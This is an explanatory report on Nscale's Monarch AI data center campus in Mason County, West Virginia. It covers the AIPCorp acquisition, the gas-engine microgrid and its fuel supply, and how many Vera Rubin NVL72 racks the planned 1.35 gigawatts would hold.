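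The reported reasons also vary by site. At Loughton, the grid could not supply power soon enough, while at Monarch, part of the problem was apparently that the power would not come from the grid. Both problems could have arisen even if Nscale were an excellent builder. Microsoft had also let many preliminary deals with other suppliers lapse in 2024 and 2025, so dropping one with Nscale was not unusual.

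Demand for the capacity held up. Anthropic signed for the first building within months of Microsoft's departure and then discussed taking another. Google turned Monarch down even though it was short of computing. Investors were more worried about the neoclouds' debts than about demand. In the month before 20 October, shares in Nscale's rivals CoreWeave and Nebius fell 28% and 27%, EconoTimes reports.

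Anthropic's signature is only weak evidence that Nscale can build, though. Anthropic's payments depend on delivery, and it may be able to leave if Nscale is late. With those protections, a customer that has other sources of computing can sign with a supplier it considers risky. The contract does show that Anthropic wants the machines and will pay a high price for them.

Pruning is the better explanation of the two, but doubts about Nscale may also have played a part. A company ranking its sites considers how likely each supplier is to finish on time, and Nscale's unbuilt projects may have counted against Monarch. It would help to know whether Microsoft dropped similar sites run by other suppliers in the same months, or replaced Monarch with capacity from one of Nscale's rivals, but neither Bloomberg's reported account nor Semafor's settles that.

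## What did Nscale get when it bought AIPCorp?

Nscale got a partly prepared site and the people who had been preparing it. AIPCorp had the right to buy the land, state certification for a private power system, an order for gas engines and plans for supplying them with fuel. These were valuable because each can take years to arrange. But AIPCorp had no working power plant or data center, and nearly all of the construction remained to be done.

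### A seven-week-old company with an older project

AIPCorp was formed on 28 January 2026, according to The Information, and agreed to be sold 47 days later. The Information describes it as the product of a merger between Fidelis New Energy, a Houston company that develops energy projects, and the investment firm 8090 Industries. According to AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026), the two companies founded it together to own and operate Monarch. That is probably more accurate, since 8090 continued as a separate investment firm. The announcements do not include how much of AIPCorp each company owned.

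Fidelis's first plan for Mason County was a hydrogen plant called the Mountaineer GigaSystem, which it announced with Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, in August 2023. The plant would make hydrogen from natural gas and store the resulting carbon dioxide underground. A data center called the Monarch Cloud Campus would run on the hydrogen and could eventually draw about 1,000 megawatts. BeBeez (2026) covered Nscale's talks to buy the site with a Fidelis picture still labeled "Monarch_GigaSystem".

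The current plan is to leave out the hydrogen and burn the gas directly. West Virginia made this easier in 2025 by changing a law that had required renewable energy in microgrid districts.

Accounts differ on how long the project had been under way. AIPCorp dates Fidelis's work on Monarch to 2021, while The Information credits Fidelis with three years of development, which roughly matches the hydrogen announcement. Nscale said AIPCorp's team had "nearly a decade of experience and continuity in AI infrastructure development", which can only refer to the team's earlier work. Even the shorter periods include time spent on a different project, so Fidelis had not spent five years designing a gas-powered campus for AI, though it could reuse what it had learned about the land and gas supply.

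### What changed hands

| Part of the project | What AIPCorp had in March 2026 | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Land | rights to acquire 2,250 acres | buying the land |
| Legal status | state certification as a microgrid | getting an air permit for the planned engines |
| Engines | an order for 2 gigawatts of gas generator sets | delivery and installation |
| Fuel | plans to use several gas pipelines | finishing the supply to the site |

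AIPCorp's rights to the land, which Aker mentioned in its March notice, may have been options to buy it. Developers often use options to control a large site cheaply while they look for permits and customers. If so, Nscale still had to pay for the land after buying the company. Cole (2026) reports in *The Chestnut Grove Caught in the Middle* that the planned campus includes the former Clements State Nursery, where a little over an acre of American chestnut trees still grows.

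Nscale also expected to get permits and power agreements, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale in Talks to Acquire 8GW West Virginia AI Data Center Site* (2026). The state was still reviewing the air permit for the engines in December, so BeBeez's report that the property had already cleared the necessary regulatory obstacles was too optimistic. Microgrid certification gave the project a legal framework for producing and selling power, but it did not permit Nscale to run hundreds of engines.

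The engine order may have been the most valuable part of the purchase. AIPCorp had contracted with Caterpillar and its regional distributor, Boyd CAT, for 2 gigawatts of generator sets, with deliveries to start in September 2026, according to EnergyTech's *NScale Acquires 8-GW Monarch Compute Campus Project in West Virginia*. Nscale announced a collaboration with Caterpillar as part of its own plans, but the supply arrangement seems to have come with AIPCorp. The Information reports waiting lists of several years for the equipment usually used in a power plant of this size, so a developer starting from scratch in March would have struggled to get power by late 2027.

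It is less clear who would own the gas supply. AIPCorp said in its release that Fidelis developed the gas infrastructure, and it mentioned several pipelines, including the 30-mile Prosperity Line within West Virginia. Nscale said it was buying AIPCorp and taking on the staff of both AIPCorp and Fidelis, but it did not say it was buying Fidelis. If the pipeline project stayed with Fidelis or another company, Nscale would own the engines but depend on someone else to deliver the gas.

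### Nscale Energy & Power

The AIPCorp and Fidelis staff were to form the core of a new Nscale division in Houston, Nscale Energy & Power. Daniel Shapiro, AIPCorp's co-founder and chief executive, heads the division, and Bengt Jarlsjo, another co-founder, is his deputy. The two have worked together for more than 20 years.

AIPCorp says the pair have experience in site selection, government relations, project finance, construction and plant operation. Most of these are skills for getting a project ready to build. The list doesn't include the name or size of any power plant they have run. Monarch's plant would be very large, and keeping its hundreds of engines running around the clock would take different skills from choosing a site and persuading a state government to support it.

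Nscale said the division would also support future development around the world. It soon had a use for that help at Loughton, where it needs an alternative to grid power. If Shapiro's team can solve problems like this, Nscale will have gained more from the purchase than the Monarch campus.

The division might also sell electricity. AIPCorp says Monarch's certification allows it to supply "AI Factories and other industrial customers". Nscale has not announced any such customers, and they would probably need to be close to the site unless Nscale connected to the public grid.

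### The price and the closing date

On 16 March Nscale signed what AIPCorp called a "definitive agreement", which is a binding contract of sale and so a much firmer commitment than the Microsoft letter. A buyer takes ownership only at closing, once both sides have met the contract's conditions. Nscale wrote "Acquires" in its headline, but in the text below it accurately said it had "signed an agreement to acquire" AIPCorp.

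The March announcements did not give a closing date, and on 27 March Aker (2026) described the purchase as not yet complete. On 8 May, Aker put its stake in Nscale at 22.8%, close to the 22.7% it had expected to hold after the purchase and well below the 23.9% it had expected before it. Nscale may therefore have issued the new shares by then. But Aker's figure was "fully diluted", which means it counted shares that Nscale had promised but not yet issued, so it could have fallen before the deal closed.

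Nscale probably closed the purchase before 25 August, when it signed its agreements with Anthropic for the first building. This is an inference, based on the risk of promising $44.6 billion worth of computing at a site that another company still controlled.

The companies did not announce a price either. Aker said Nscale would pay in cash and shares, and its figures allow a rough estimate of the share part:

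1. Aker expected the purchase to reduce its fully diluted stake from 23.9% to 22.7%.
2. If Aker kept the same number of shares, the total number must have grown by about 5.3%, since 23.9 divided by 22.7 is 1.053.
3. Nscale's funding round that month valued the company at $14.6 billion, so the new shares would have been worth about $770 million.

Because Aker rounded its percentages, the estimate could range from about $700 million to $840 million. It assumes that all the new shares went to AIPCorp's owners and that the two sides used the valuation from the funding round. The cash would be in addition to this, and the amount is unknown.

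The estimated share payment is a lot of money for rights to land, an engine order and a team, but it is small next to the cost of the campus. EnergyTech cites construction costs of $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, which comes to $13.5 billion to $27 billion for 1.35 gigawatts. The share payment is 3% to 6% of that. If buying AIPCorp brought the opening forward by even a few months, it could easily have been worth the price.

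Nscale Global Holdings bought AIPCorp in March. In early May, a reorganization placed Nscale Global Holdings under a new parent, Nscale Limited, as Rijo reports. People who buy shares in Nscale's planned stock market listing would own their part of Monarch through Nscale Limited.

### 8090 Industries on both sides

8090 Industries had helped found AIPCorp and had just co-led Nscale's funding round. Nscale's announcement of the round, a week before the agreement, quoted 8090's co-founder, Rayyan Islam, praising Nscale for integrating AI infrastructure "from energy and data centers to compute and orchestration", but did not mention AIPCorp or West Virginia.

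Nscale disclosed 8090's part in AIPCorp when it announced the purchase. Investors in Nscale may have known earlier, because Gardizy's *Nvidia Cloud Ally Nscale in Talks* cited fundraising documents and people with knowledge of the negotiations.

An investor on both sides of a sale gains from a higher price as a seller but loses from it as a shareholder in the buyer, so the price it prefers depends on how much of each company it owns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 8090 owned half of AIPCorp and 5% of Nscale. Every extra $100 million that Nscale paid in cash would bring 8090 $50 million as a seller and cost it about $5 million as a shareholder, so 8090 would gain even if Nscale overpaid. Its real stakes could be quite different, but the two effects would cancel out only if it had owned the same percentage of both companies.

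The Information reports that documents Goldman Sachs prepared for Nscale's fundraising projected revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming the AIPCorp purchase went through. Monarch could not have produced much of that increase, because its first computing capacity was not due until late 2027. Even at the rate Anthropic later agreed to pay, running all 1.35 gigawatts for a full year would bring in only about $22 billion. The forecast may have used a broader measure than revenue earned during the year. If not, it was far too optimistic. Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, less than a tenth of the forecast for the full year.

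Some features of the deal would have helped keep the price reasonable. Morgan Stanley and the law firm Latham & Watkins advised Nscale, while AIPCorp had its own bank, Greenhill, and Fidelis had its own lawyers. Aker also had good reason to object to an inflated price, because the purchase shrank its stake in Nscale and Aker had no announced interest in AIPCorp. Its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, sat on Nscale's board, and Aker told its own shareholders that it expected the deal to create "material value".

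Aker had a financial interest in the deal it was judging, however. About half of the increase in its net asset value in the first quarter came from its stake in Nscale, so it stood to gain from anything that made Nscale more attractive to new investors. A huge American site would attract them even if Nscale had paid too much for it.

The companies' announcements do not make clear how the board dealt with the conflict. Nscale named seven directors on 9 March and did not identify any of them as a representative of 8090. Three of the seven, Sheryl Sandberg, Susan Decker and Nick Clegg, had only just joined. Nscale's release on the purchase and Aker's notice do not mention a committee of independent directors, a vote by the other shareholders or an outside opinion that the price was fair. A private company can take such steps without announcing them, so the omission does not show that the board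 ignored the conflict.

English company law requires directors to declare their own interests in a proposed deal, but a private company generally doesn't need a shareholder vote to buy something from one of its investors. In the US, a company that files a Form S-1 to list its shares must also describe significant dealings with its directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. Whether that covers 8090 depends on the size of its stake, which Nscale did not disclose in March.

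None of this shows that Nscale overpaid. Amazon and Meta had reportedly looked at the site too, which suggests it had value to buyers with no connection to 8090. But outside shareholders would need to know the full price and 8090's stakes in both companies to judge whether the deal was fair to them.

### Should a computing company own its power plant?

Nscale could have used Monarch without buying it. AIPCorp's founders had set up the company to own and operate the campus, so it might have built the power plant and rented space to Nscale, much as Ionic Digital does in Texas.

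The best reason for Nscale to buy AIPCorp was to avoid depending on a landlord for electricity. Once Nscale had installed tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips at a campus with no grid connection, it could not have switched to another supplier. AIPCorp could then have demanded a higher price or neglected the engines. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a common solution is for one company to own both parts of the business. A long contract can also help, but it is hard to write one that covers everything that could go wrong with a new power plant over many years.

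Cheap electricity is a much weaker reason to own the plant. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, running Anthropic's 460 megawatts nonstop would take about $240 million of electricity a year. Anthropic would pay Nscale about $7.4 billion a year at full value, so electricity would amount to roughly 3% of revenue, and halving its price would help Nscale only slightly. A one-month delay to the whole building would postpone more than $600 million of revenue, more than two years' worth of electricity at that price. Owning the plant makes sense mainly if it gets the computers running sooner or keeps them running more reliably.

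Nscale's ownership may not do either. The company now has to manage gas supply, engine maintenance and air permits as well as data centers. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Nscale on Acquisition of American Intelligence & Power Corporation* (2026) shows that the firm assigned specialists in real estate, construction and federal energy regulation to the purchase, which gives some idea of how far the business extends beyond renting out GPUs. Shapiro's team knows the project well, but it had not yet brought the plant into operation, and Nscale had not run a power business of this kind before.

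Owning the plant also takes capital on top of what Nscale must spend on chips. A specialist power company could have raised some of the money and taken some of the loss if the project failed. Nscale has some protection because it could probably sell surplus engines. Stu Pann, a senior adviser to Nscale, told The Information that oil rigs, power plants and other data centers already use Caterpillar's engines. Nscale would have a harder time recovering what it spent on foundations, pipelines and permits for one site in West Virginia.

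Permits are a risk for tenants too, but a tenant can often make its payments depend on the landlord getting the power plant approved and running. Nscale gave up that protection when it became the owner, and Anthropic now has it through its own agreements with Nscale. If the plant is late, Nscale will have idle chips and no landlord to claim compensation from.

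## How would the campus make its own electricity?

The campus would burn natural gas in hundreds of engines, each turning its own generator. Nscale has asked the state for permission to run 864 main engines with a combined output of 2.16 gigawatts, which is 20% more than the campus should need at its peak. Because the campus would have no grid connection, the engines and some batteries would have to match every change in the computers' demand. The plant would also need an uninterrupted gas supply, possibly through a single pipeline.

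### From the pipeline to the computers

The gas would come through the Prosperity Line, which would run north from Putnam County. Hope Gas, a utility based in Morgantown, West Virginia, says it will invest in the $250 million pipeline and operate it.

Measured AI gives the fullest account of the plant, based on Nscale's filings with the state:

1. Gas reaches the site at 1,200 to 1,400 pounds per square inch, far too high a pressure for the engines.
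2. Three stations bring the pressure down to less than 150 pounds. Gas cools as it expands, so six heaters warm it first.
3. Each engine burns the gas and produces 3,513 horsepower. That is more than the engines of the largest towboats on this part of the Ohio River, according to Ross (2026), in *Point Pleasant data center*.
4. The engine turns a generator with an output of 2.5 megawatts.
5. Catalysts clean the exhaust, and radiators release the engine's heat into the air.
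6. The electricity goes to one wing of a data center.

Large gas engines typically turn about 40% of the energy in their fuel into electricity. Nearly all of the loss occurs in the engine, since the generator converts about 95% of the engine's 2.62 megawatts (3,513 horsepower) into electricity. With the campus at its peak, the engines would give off about 2.7 gigawatts of heat, 1.5 times their electrical output.

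Nscale would arrange the engines in 12 groups of 72, called power nodes. Each of the three data centers is shaped like an H, with four wings around a central core, and each wing has its own node.

The permit application rules out any link to the local utility's grid, according to Measured AI.

### Counting the engines

The 864 engines in the application would produce 2.16 gigawatts at 2.5 megawatts each, so the "2 gigawatts" AIPCorp ordered from Caterpillar may be a rounded figure. If the order was for exactly 2 gigawatts, it covers only 800 engines, and Nscale still needs another 64.

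By February 2026, AIPCorp had signed the agreement to buy the engines. Caterpillar was to deliver them from September 2026 through August 2027, according to RERMag's *American Intelligence & Power, Caterpillar and Boyd CAT to Deploy Two Gigawatts* (2026). At an even pace, 72 of the 864 engines would arrive each month, which is one node. Caterpillar's finance arm is lending money for the purchase, and Boyd CAT is to provide on-site support.

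Reports disagree about the generator model. Modern Power Systems' *Caterpillar to supply 2 GW to AIP's Monarch campus* reports that the order was for G3516 sets, but Measured AI found the G3520K in the permit application. Both belong to the G3500 series that Nscale named in March. The last two digits give the number of cylinders, so the G3520K is the larger engine. AIPCorp or Nscale may have switched models after the order. A switch would also explain why The Information reported roughly 1,000 generators, the number of 2-megawatt sets needed to make 2 gigawatts.

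Caterpillar (2025) sells a version of the G3520 rated at 3.1 megawatts for standby power and for helping the grid when demand is high. Monarch's engines would have to run around the clock, and makers usually rate an engine lower for continuous work, so the 2.5-megawatt figure is the right one for Monarch.

The widely reported total of 984 engines includes 120 smaller or less frequently used machines. Ross says that six of these burn natural gas and the rest burn diesel. Measured AI's list is shorter:

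| Equipment | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Caterpillar G3520K, gas | 864 | main power |
| Caterpillar C175-20, diesel | 48 | emergency power |
| Generac SD-1000, diesel | 12 | backup power |
| Clarke, diesel | 6 | pumping water in a fire |
| Fuel heaters, gas | 6 | warming the gas supply |

These add up to 936, which is 48 short of Ross's total. That is also the number of large diesel sets, so Measured AI may have missed a second group of them, or Ross's total may count one group twice. The six gas-burning machines in Ross's count are probably the heaters, which are not engines. None of this affects the plant's main output, because both accounts list 864 main engines.

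### Why 1.35 gigawatts of computing needs 2 gigawatts of power

On its page about the campus, Nscale now puts the first phase at 1.38 gigawatts of computing, slightly more than the Microsoft letter covered. That is exactly three times Anthropic's 460 megawatts. Combining this with the figures in the permit application shows where the rest of the power would go:

| | One wing | One building | All three buildings |
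|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 115 MW | 460 MW | 1,380 MW |
| Peak demand, including cooling and losses | 150 MW | 600 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Installed generation | 180 MW | 720 MW | 2,160 MW |
| Engines beyond peak demand | 12 | 48 | 144 |

Cooling, electrical losses and other equipment would add as much as 420 megawatts, or about 30%, to the computers' demand. Cooling probably accounts for most of that. The campus would release its heat through dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator and need more electricity in hot weather than cooling towers that evaporate water. The average addition over a year should therefore be well below 30%.

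This breakdown assumes that Nscale's 1.38 gigawatts counts only the computing equipment. Measured AI interprets the 1.35 gigawatts in the Microsoft letter as already including cooling and distribution. If so, the computers would draw less than the table shows, and Nscale would have left a much larger margin between its advertised capacity and its peak demand.

The remaining 360 megawatts is spare generation. Engines that run all year need regular oil changes, new spark plugs and eventually an overhaul, and some will break down between services. A data center on the public grid can leave this problem to the utility, which can draw power from other plants.

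### How many engines can fail?

At peak demand, 144 of the 864 engines could be out of service before Nscale had to cut computing, provided the failures were spread evenly across the nodes. Each node has only 12 spares, so if a 13th engine stopped in one node, its wing would run short of power even if other nodes still had spare engines.

How often that would happen depends heavily on how well Nscale maintains the engines. If each engine is available 95% of the time, about four engines per node are out at once on average, and a node falls short for about half an hour a year. At 90% availability, about seven are out on average, and a node falls short for about nine days a year. These estimates assume that failures are independent and demand is always at its peak.

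If the four nodes at a building shared power, pooling their 48 spare engines, the shortage at 90% availability would shrink from nine days a year to an hour or two. The plans may allow for this, since Measured AI describes a drawing in which each node's output runs toward the data center and the neighboring nodes.

Spare engines help much less when a fault affects all the engines at once. A software error could shut down a whole node, and a break in the gas supply could stop the entire plant. By a rough estimate, a full 30-mile, 24-inch pipeline at the reported pressure holds about three hours' worth of the plant's fuel, and the engines could not use all of it. AIPCorp spoke of drawing on several pipelines. If these followed separate routes, they would protect against a gas cut better than extra engines would.

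The diesel generators could not replace the gas plant. Caterpillar's C175-20 is typically rated at about 4 megawatts, so 48 of them and the 12 smaller Generac units would produce around 200 megawatts, a ninth of the campus's peak demand. That might keep pumps, controls and network equipment running while most of the computers shut down. The application assumes the emergency generators would run only 100 hours a year.

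### Following the computers' demand

AI training is hard for a small power system to supply. Thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation, pause to exchange results, and then start again, so their power demand rises and falls together. *Measured AI* reports swings of 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second.

A generator's supply has to match demand almost exactly at every moment. When demand jumps, the engines slow down slightly, and the frequency of the current falls until they burn more fuel. On a large public grid, the jump is spread across thousands of spinning machines. Monarch would have only its own engines, and a 20-megawatt swing is about 13% of one wing's peak demand.

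Caterpillar says its fast-response generator sets can go from zero to full load in about seven seconds, according to Measured AI. That is quick for an engine but far too slow for swings that last a fraction of a second. The diesel sets would be no better, because they are engines too. It is unclear whether Caterpillar's claim applies to the G3520K, since the original order named a different model.

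Batteries can respond in thousandths of a second. Nscale plans to connect them alongside the generators. They would discharge when demand jumped and recharge when it dropped, keeping the load on the engines nearly steady. The batteries could also keep the computers running for a few seconds after a fault while other engines took over.

Neither job takes much stored energy. Supplying a whole wing at its peak for seven seconds would use about 0.3 megawatt-hours, roughly what four or five electric cars hold. But the batteries would have to deliver 150 megawatts, so their power matters much more than their storage. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, lists the battery capacity as unspecified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the system could handle the largest swings, such as a training run that stops suddenly across an entire building.

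### Why not use large turbines?

A conventional plant of this size would use a few large gas turbines, which work like jet engines. The most efficient design, called combined cycle, uses the turbines' hot exhaust to make steam that drives another generator. It turns about 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A large turbine on its own is usually no more efficient than Monarch's engines.

If demand stayed at its peak around the clock and gas cost an illustrative $3.50 per million British thermal units, Monarch's engines would burn about $470 million worth of fuel a year. A combined-cycle plant would burn about $130 million less. But opening Anthropic's building one month sooner would bring forward more revenue than the combined-cycle plant would save in four years, and because large turbines have waiting lists, using engines could bring the opening forward by much more than a month.

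Small units also need less spare capacity. Four 450-megawatt turbines would just cover the campus's peak demand, but losing one would remove a quarter of the supply. Nscale would need a fifth turbine to cover that loss, and a sixth in case one broke down while another was under repair. The six would total 2.7 gigawatts, compared with 2.16 for the engines. When one engine fails, the other 71 in its node can make up the difference by slightly increasing their output.

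The engines' main disadvantage is maintenance. The 864 engines have 20 cylinders each, or 17,280 in total. If each engine needed a service every 2,000 hours, running them all continuously would mean about ten services a day. ICAC (2026), a trade group for makers of pollution controls, advises data centers to replace small power sources with larger ones where they can, because larger units take up less space, run more steadily and need less maintenance. ICAC does not compare gas engines directly with turbines, but its point about maintenance applies to Monarch.

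The purchase costs of the two kinds of plant are harder to compare because turbine prices have risen as waiting lists have grown. Nscale's choice makes sense mainly because it could get the engines soon. Combined cycle would probably be better for a plant meant to run for 30 years with no tenant waiting.

### How much gas would it burn?

At its peak demand of 1.8 gigawatts, the campus would use 43,200 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. With engines that are 40% efficient, that would require 108,000 megawatt-hours of fuel energy. A million cubic feet of natural gas contains about 304 megawatt-hours, so the plant would burn about 355 million cubic feet a day. Measured AI estimates 300 to 400 million. Running every engine at full output would take about 425 million.

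Appalachian wells produce roughly 35 billion cubic feet of natural gas a day, about a hundred times what the campus would use. One producer, Antero, produced a record 3.9 billion cubic feet a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News, though that figure also counts liquids by their energy content. Monarch would need about 9% as much.

Getting the gas to the site is the harder part. Hope Gas is building the local pipeline, but neither it nor Nscale has publicly named the supplier or the larger pipeline the gas will come from. Measured AI thinks the most likely source is Mountaineer XPress, an interstate pipeline that crosses Mason and Putnam counties. Its pressure would match what is planned for Monarch, and it can carry about 2.66 billion cubic feet a day, more than seven times what the campus needs.

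However, customers have already reserved about 98% of that capacity. The remaining 2%, about 53 million cubic feet a day, would meet only 15% of Monarch's peak demand. Nscale would have to buy gas from a company that already holds space on the line, take over another customer's reservation or find another route. These arrangements are common in the gas business, but they would make Monarch depend on another supplier's contract as much as on Caterpillar's.

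Hope Gas planned to start work on the Prosperity Line in April 2026 and finish by the end of the year. In mid-June, the state was still reviewing permits for the line, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026). The application covers 24-inch and 30-inch pipe, although Hope Gas has described only a 24-inch line for the first phase.

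All 864 of Monarch's main engines would burn natural gas, a fossil fuel, and GO-WV, the state's oil and gas trade group, welcomed the campus as a new use for West Virginia gas. Some reports have wrongly called the power supply renewable, possibly because of the site's earlier hydrogen plan, but that hydrogen would also have come from natural gas. Nscale says it is pursuing underground carbon storage to offset the plant's emissions, though this would not make the fuel renewable. Measured AI found no amount, date or operator for the storage plan.

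### What 8 gigawatts would require

Nscale's target for 2031 is nearly four times the size of the plant in its permit application. If it kept the same design and the same margin of spare engines, it would need:

- **Engines:** 3,200 in total, or 2,336 more than it has applied to run.
- **Buildings:** about eight more the size of the first three.
- **Gas:** about 1.3 billion cubic feet a day at peak demand, half of everything Mountaineer XPress can carry.
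- **Land:** about 4,100 acres, if the later phases were as spread out as the first.

The site may be too small for the last figure. It covers at most 2,250 acres by Nscale's count, and the air permit application describes about 1,100 acres for the first 2.16 gigawatts. At that density, the full site would hold only about 4.4 gigawatts. Some of the 1,100 acres may be empty land that Nscale could build on later. Otherwise, Nscale would have to pack the buildings and engines more tightly, buy more land or switch to larger generators. Turbines might suit the later phases better anyway, since Nscale could order them years ahead.

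Caterpillar could probably build the engines in time. Going from 2.16 gigawatts in mid-2028 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2031 would take about 670 engines a year, fewer than the 800 or so in the first year's order. But Caterpillar would have to keep supplying one customer at nearly that rate for three and a half years.

Most of the expansion is not under contract. The Caterpillar order covers a quarter of the 8-gigawatt target, and Modern Power Systems describes it as a first order, with the rest planned over time. Anthropic's building would need 720 megawatts of generation, or 9% of the target, and no other customer has signed for space.

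The state has not yet approved even the first phase. West Virginia DEP's *NSR Permit Applications* lists Monarch among its current applications, and the preliminary review that Meadows described on 1 December covers only the 864 engines. Nscale's March release describes 8 gigawatts only as a "potential", and its page about the campus says it would expand "as workload demand grows". ENR's *New $250M W.Va. Gas Pipeline Set to Begin Construction* likewise says the campus might eventually generate "up to 8 gigawatts". The additional 6 gigawatts are still only an ambition, while the 2-gigawatt plant has an engine order, a pipeline project and a customer for a third of its computing capacity.

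## What are Vera Rubin NVL72 systems, and how many would fill 1.35 gigawatts?

A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack is a computer the size of a large cabinet that contains 72 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. About 6,000 of these racks would fill 1.35 gigawatts, and about 2,000 would fill the 460-megawatt building that Anthropic has signed for. Both estimates assume that the advertised power covers only the racks and that every rack can run at full power, so Nscale could install considerably fewer or more.

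### Inside a rack

The rack also holds 36 Vera CPUs, general-purpose processors that run ordinary software and supply the GPUs with data. NVIDIA lists 288 gigabytes of fast memory for each GPU, or 20.7 terabytes per rack, plus up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to the CPUs.

NVIDIA links so many GPUs because the biggest AI models do not fit on one chip. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns during training) would take up 5 terabytes in the compact 4-bit format that Rubin GPUs process fastest, so it would need the memory of at least 18 GPUs. Those GPUs have to exchange results continually while the model runs. Inside the rack, NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips, carries 3 terabytes per second for each GPU. The network to other racks carries 0.45 terabytes per second per GPU, about a seventh as much.

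NVIDIA has lowered some of these specifications since its preliminary datasheet of June 2026. NVLink's speed fell from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second, and the speed of each GPU's memory fell from 22 to 19.2. Memory speed often limits how quickly a model can produce text, so customers may notice the difference. NVIDIA has not changed its figures for the GPUs' calculating speed or its main claims about the gains over older racks.

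Liquid carries away all the heat, and the trays that hold the chips have no fans. The cooling water can enter the rack at 45°C because the chips run hotter than that. Water this warm loses heat to the outside air even on a summer day, so dry coolers like those planned for Monarch can provide much of the cooling without chillers. NVIDIA expects a site in Ireland to need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year and one in Arizona to need it for much of the year. West Virginia's climate falls between the two.

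Each rack also has capacitors that smooth sharp swings in its power demand. They should help at Monarch, where the engines cannot adjust to swings lasting a fraction of a second.

The first systems appear to have shipped in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* said that NVIDIA had announced full production and was on track to launch the racks later that year. NVIDIA has since said that Taiwan's leading server makers are shipping them, but it gives no date for the first delivery. Customers should have had the systems for about a year by the time Monarch is due to open in late 2027.

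### How large are the gains?

NVIDIA compares the new rack with the GB200 NVL72, which has the same number of GPUs from the earlier Blackwell generation. It makes three main claims:

- A rack produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
- Each token costs a tenth as much.
- Training a large model within a fixed time takes a quarter as many GPUs.

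The first two claims are based on one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and one pattern of use, with long inputs and quick responses to each user. "Up to" means other uses would gain less. The training claim is a projection for a 10-trillion-parameter model.

If NVIDIA's projection is right, the same training run would need a quarter as many GPUs but a little under half the power, because each new GPU draws much more. A Blackwell rack uses up to about 120 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*, while the Vera Rubin rack can use 227. The lower power use would still be a large improvement for a site like Monarch, where the engines limit how much computing will fit.

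Nscale's earlier contracts with Microsoft mostly specify the GB300, a later Blackwell system than the one in NVIDIA's comparison. Vera Rubin's gain over those sites should therefore be smaller than NVIDIA advertises.

### What the DSX design settles

On the day Nscale announced the Microsoft letter, NVIDIA (2026) released the Vera Rubin DSX reference design, a set of plans for building data centers around these racks. Nscale contributed to the design, and NVIDIA said that Nscale and Caterpillar would bring it "to life in West Virginia".

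Developers who design every site from scratch tend to spend longer on plans and permits, and they risk installing too much or too little electrical and cooling equipment, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA and Partners Define a Repeatable Blueprint for AI Factory Data Centers*. NVIDIA intended an earlier version of DSX partly for companies with little experience of such projects, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nscale fits that description well.

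The basic building block is the scalable unit, a group of 16 racks with 1,152 GPUs and a fixed power budget. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes an example 157-acre site with 96 of these units, or 110,592 GPUs, in one building of 972,500 square feet.

Monarch's three data centers are H-shaped, a layout NVIDIA suggests where a simpler one would exceed its 500-meter limit on fiber links between GPU halls and the central network. Monarch and NVIDIA's design also both use dry coolers.

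DSX may also explain why Monarch would have so little diesel power. NVIDIA's plans provide standby generators for the central network and its cooling but let the GPUs shut down in a power failure. At the example site, that network and cooling draw 22.8 megawatts. Monarch's first three buildings would hold about four times as many GPUs, so they would need roughly 91 megawatts of backup power. Nscale plans to install roughly 200 megawatts of diesel generators, about twice that.

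NVIDIA leaves the layout, the suppliers and the size of the batteries to the operator. Builders can also choose how much of the DSX software to use. Monarch differs most from the reference site in its power supply. The reference site has a substation fed by high-voltage lines from the public grid. DSX also allows for on-site generation, but Nscale would have to make such a system work without any other source of power.

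One piece of the software could help with that by adjusting the power limits of individual GPUs every few seconds. If too many engines failed in one wing, Nscale could slow all the GPUs there slightly instead of switching off whole racks. But NVIDIA promises only a "best-effort" response to such emergencies, and the software is still a developer preview.

### Working out the number of racks

Aker's March notice gave about 430,000 GPUs for 1.35 gigawatts. The power per rack follows from that:

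1. Dividing 1.35 gigawatts by 430,000 gives about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU.
2. At 72 GPUs per rack, 430,000 GPUs would need 5,972 racks.
3. Dividing 1.35 gigawatts by 5,972 gives 226 kilowatts per rack.

NVIDIA's planning figure for a rack at its highest power setting is 227 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware reports that each GPU is rated at 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8, so the rack's 72 GPUs would draw about 166 kilowatts. The CPUs, switches and losses inside the rack would account for the rest.

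The two figures are almost too close, because the estimate leaves no power for cooling, storage or the network between racks. The 430,000 figure seems to come from dividing 1.35 gigawatts by the power of a single rack. It makes sense only if the 1.35 gigawatts covers the racks alone, or if Nscale plans to run them below full power.

The size of the buildings favors the first explanation. The largest network NVIDIA lists for joining GPUs into one cluster connects 128 scalable units, with 2,048 racks and 147,456 GPUs. At 227 kilowatts each, those racks would draw 465 megawatts. Nscale's figures imply 115 megawatts for each of the four wings in Anthropic's building, or 460 in total, which is about 1% less. Nscale has not published its floor plan, so the match could be a coincidence, but each building may well be one NVIDIA cluster of the largest listed size.

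If the racks alone draw 1.35 gigawatts, cooling and other equipment would need power beyond the advertised capacity. Monarch's permit application allows for this, with a peak demand of 1.8 gigawatts. The racks would then use 75% of the peak, leaving 25% for overhead, including losses. That is somewhat more than the 20% NVIDIA assigns to facility overhead in an example.

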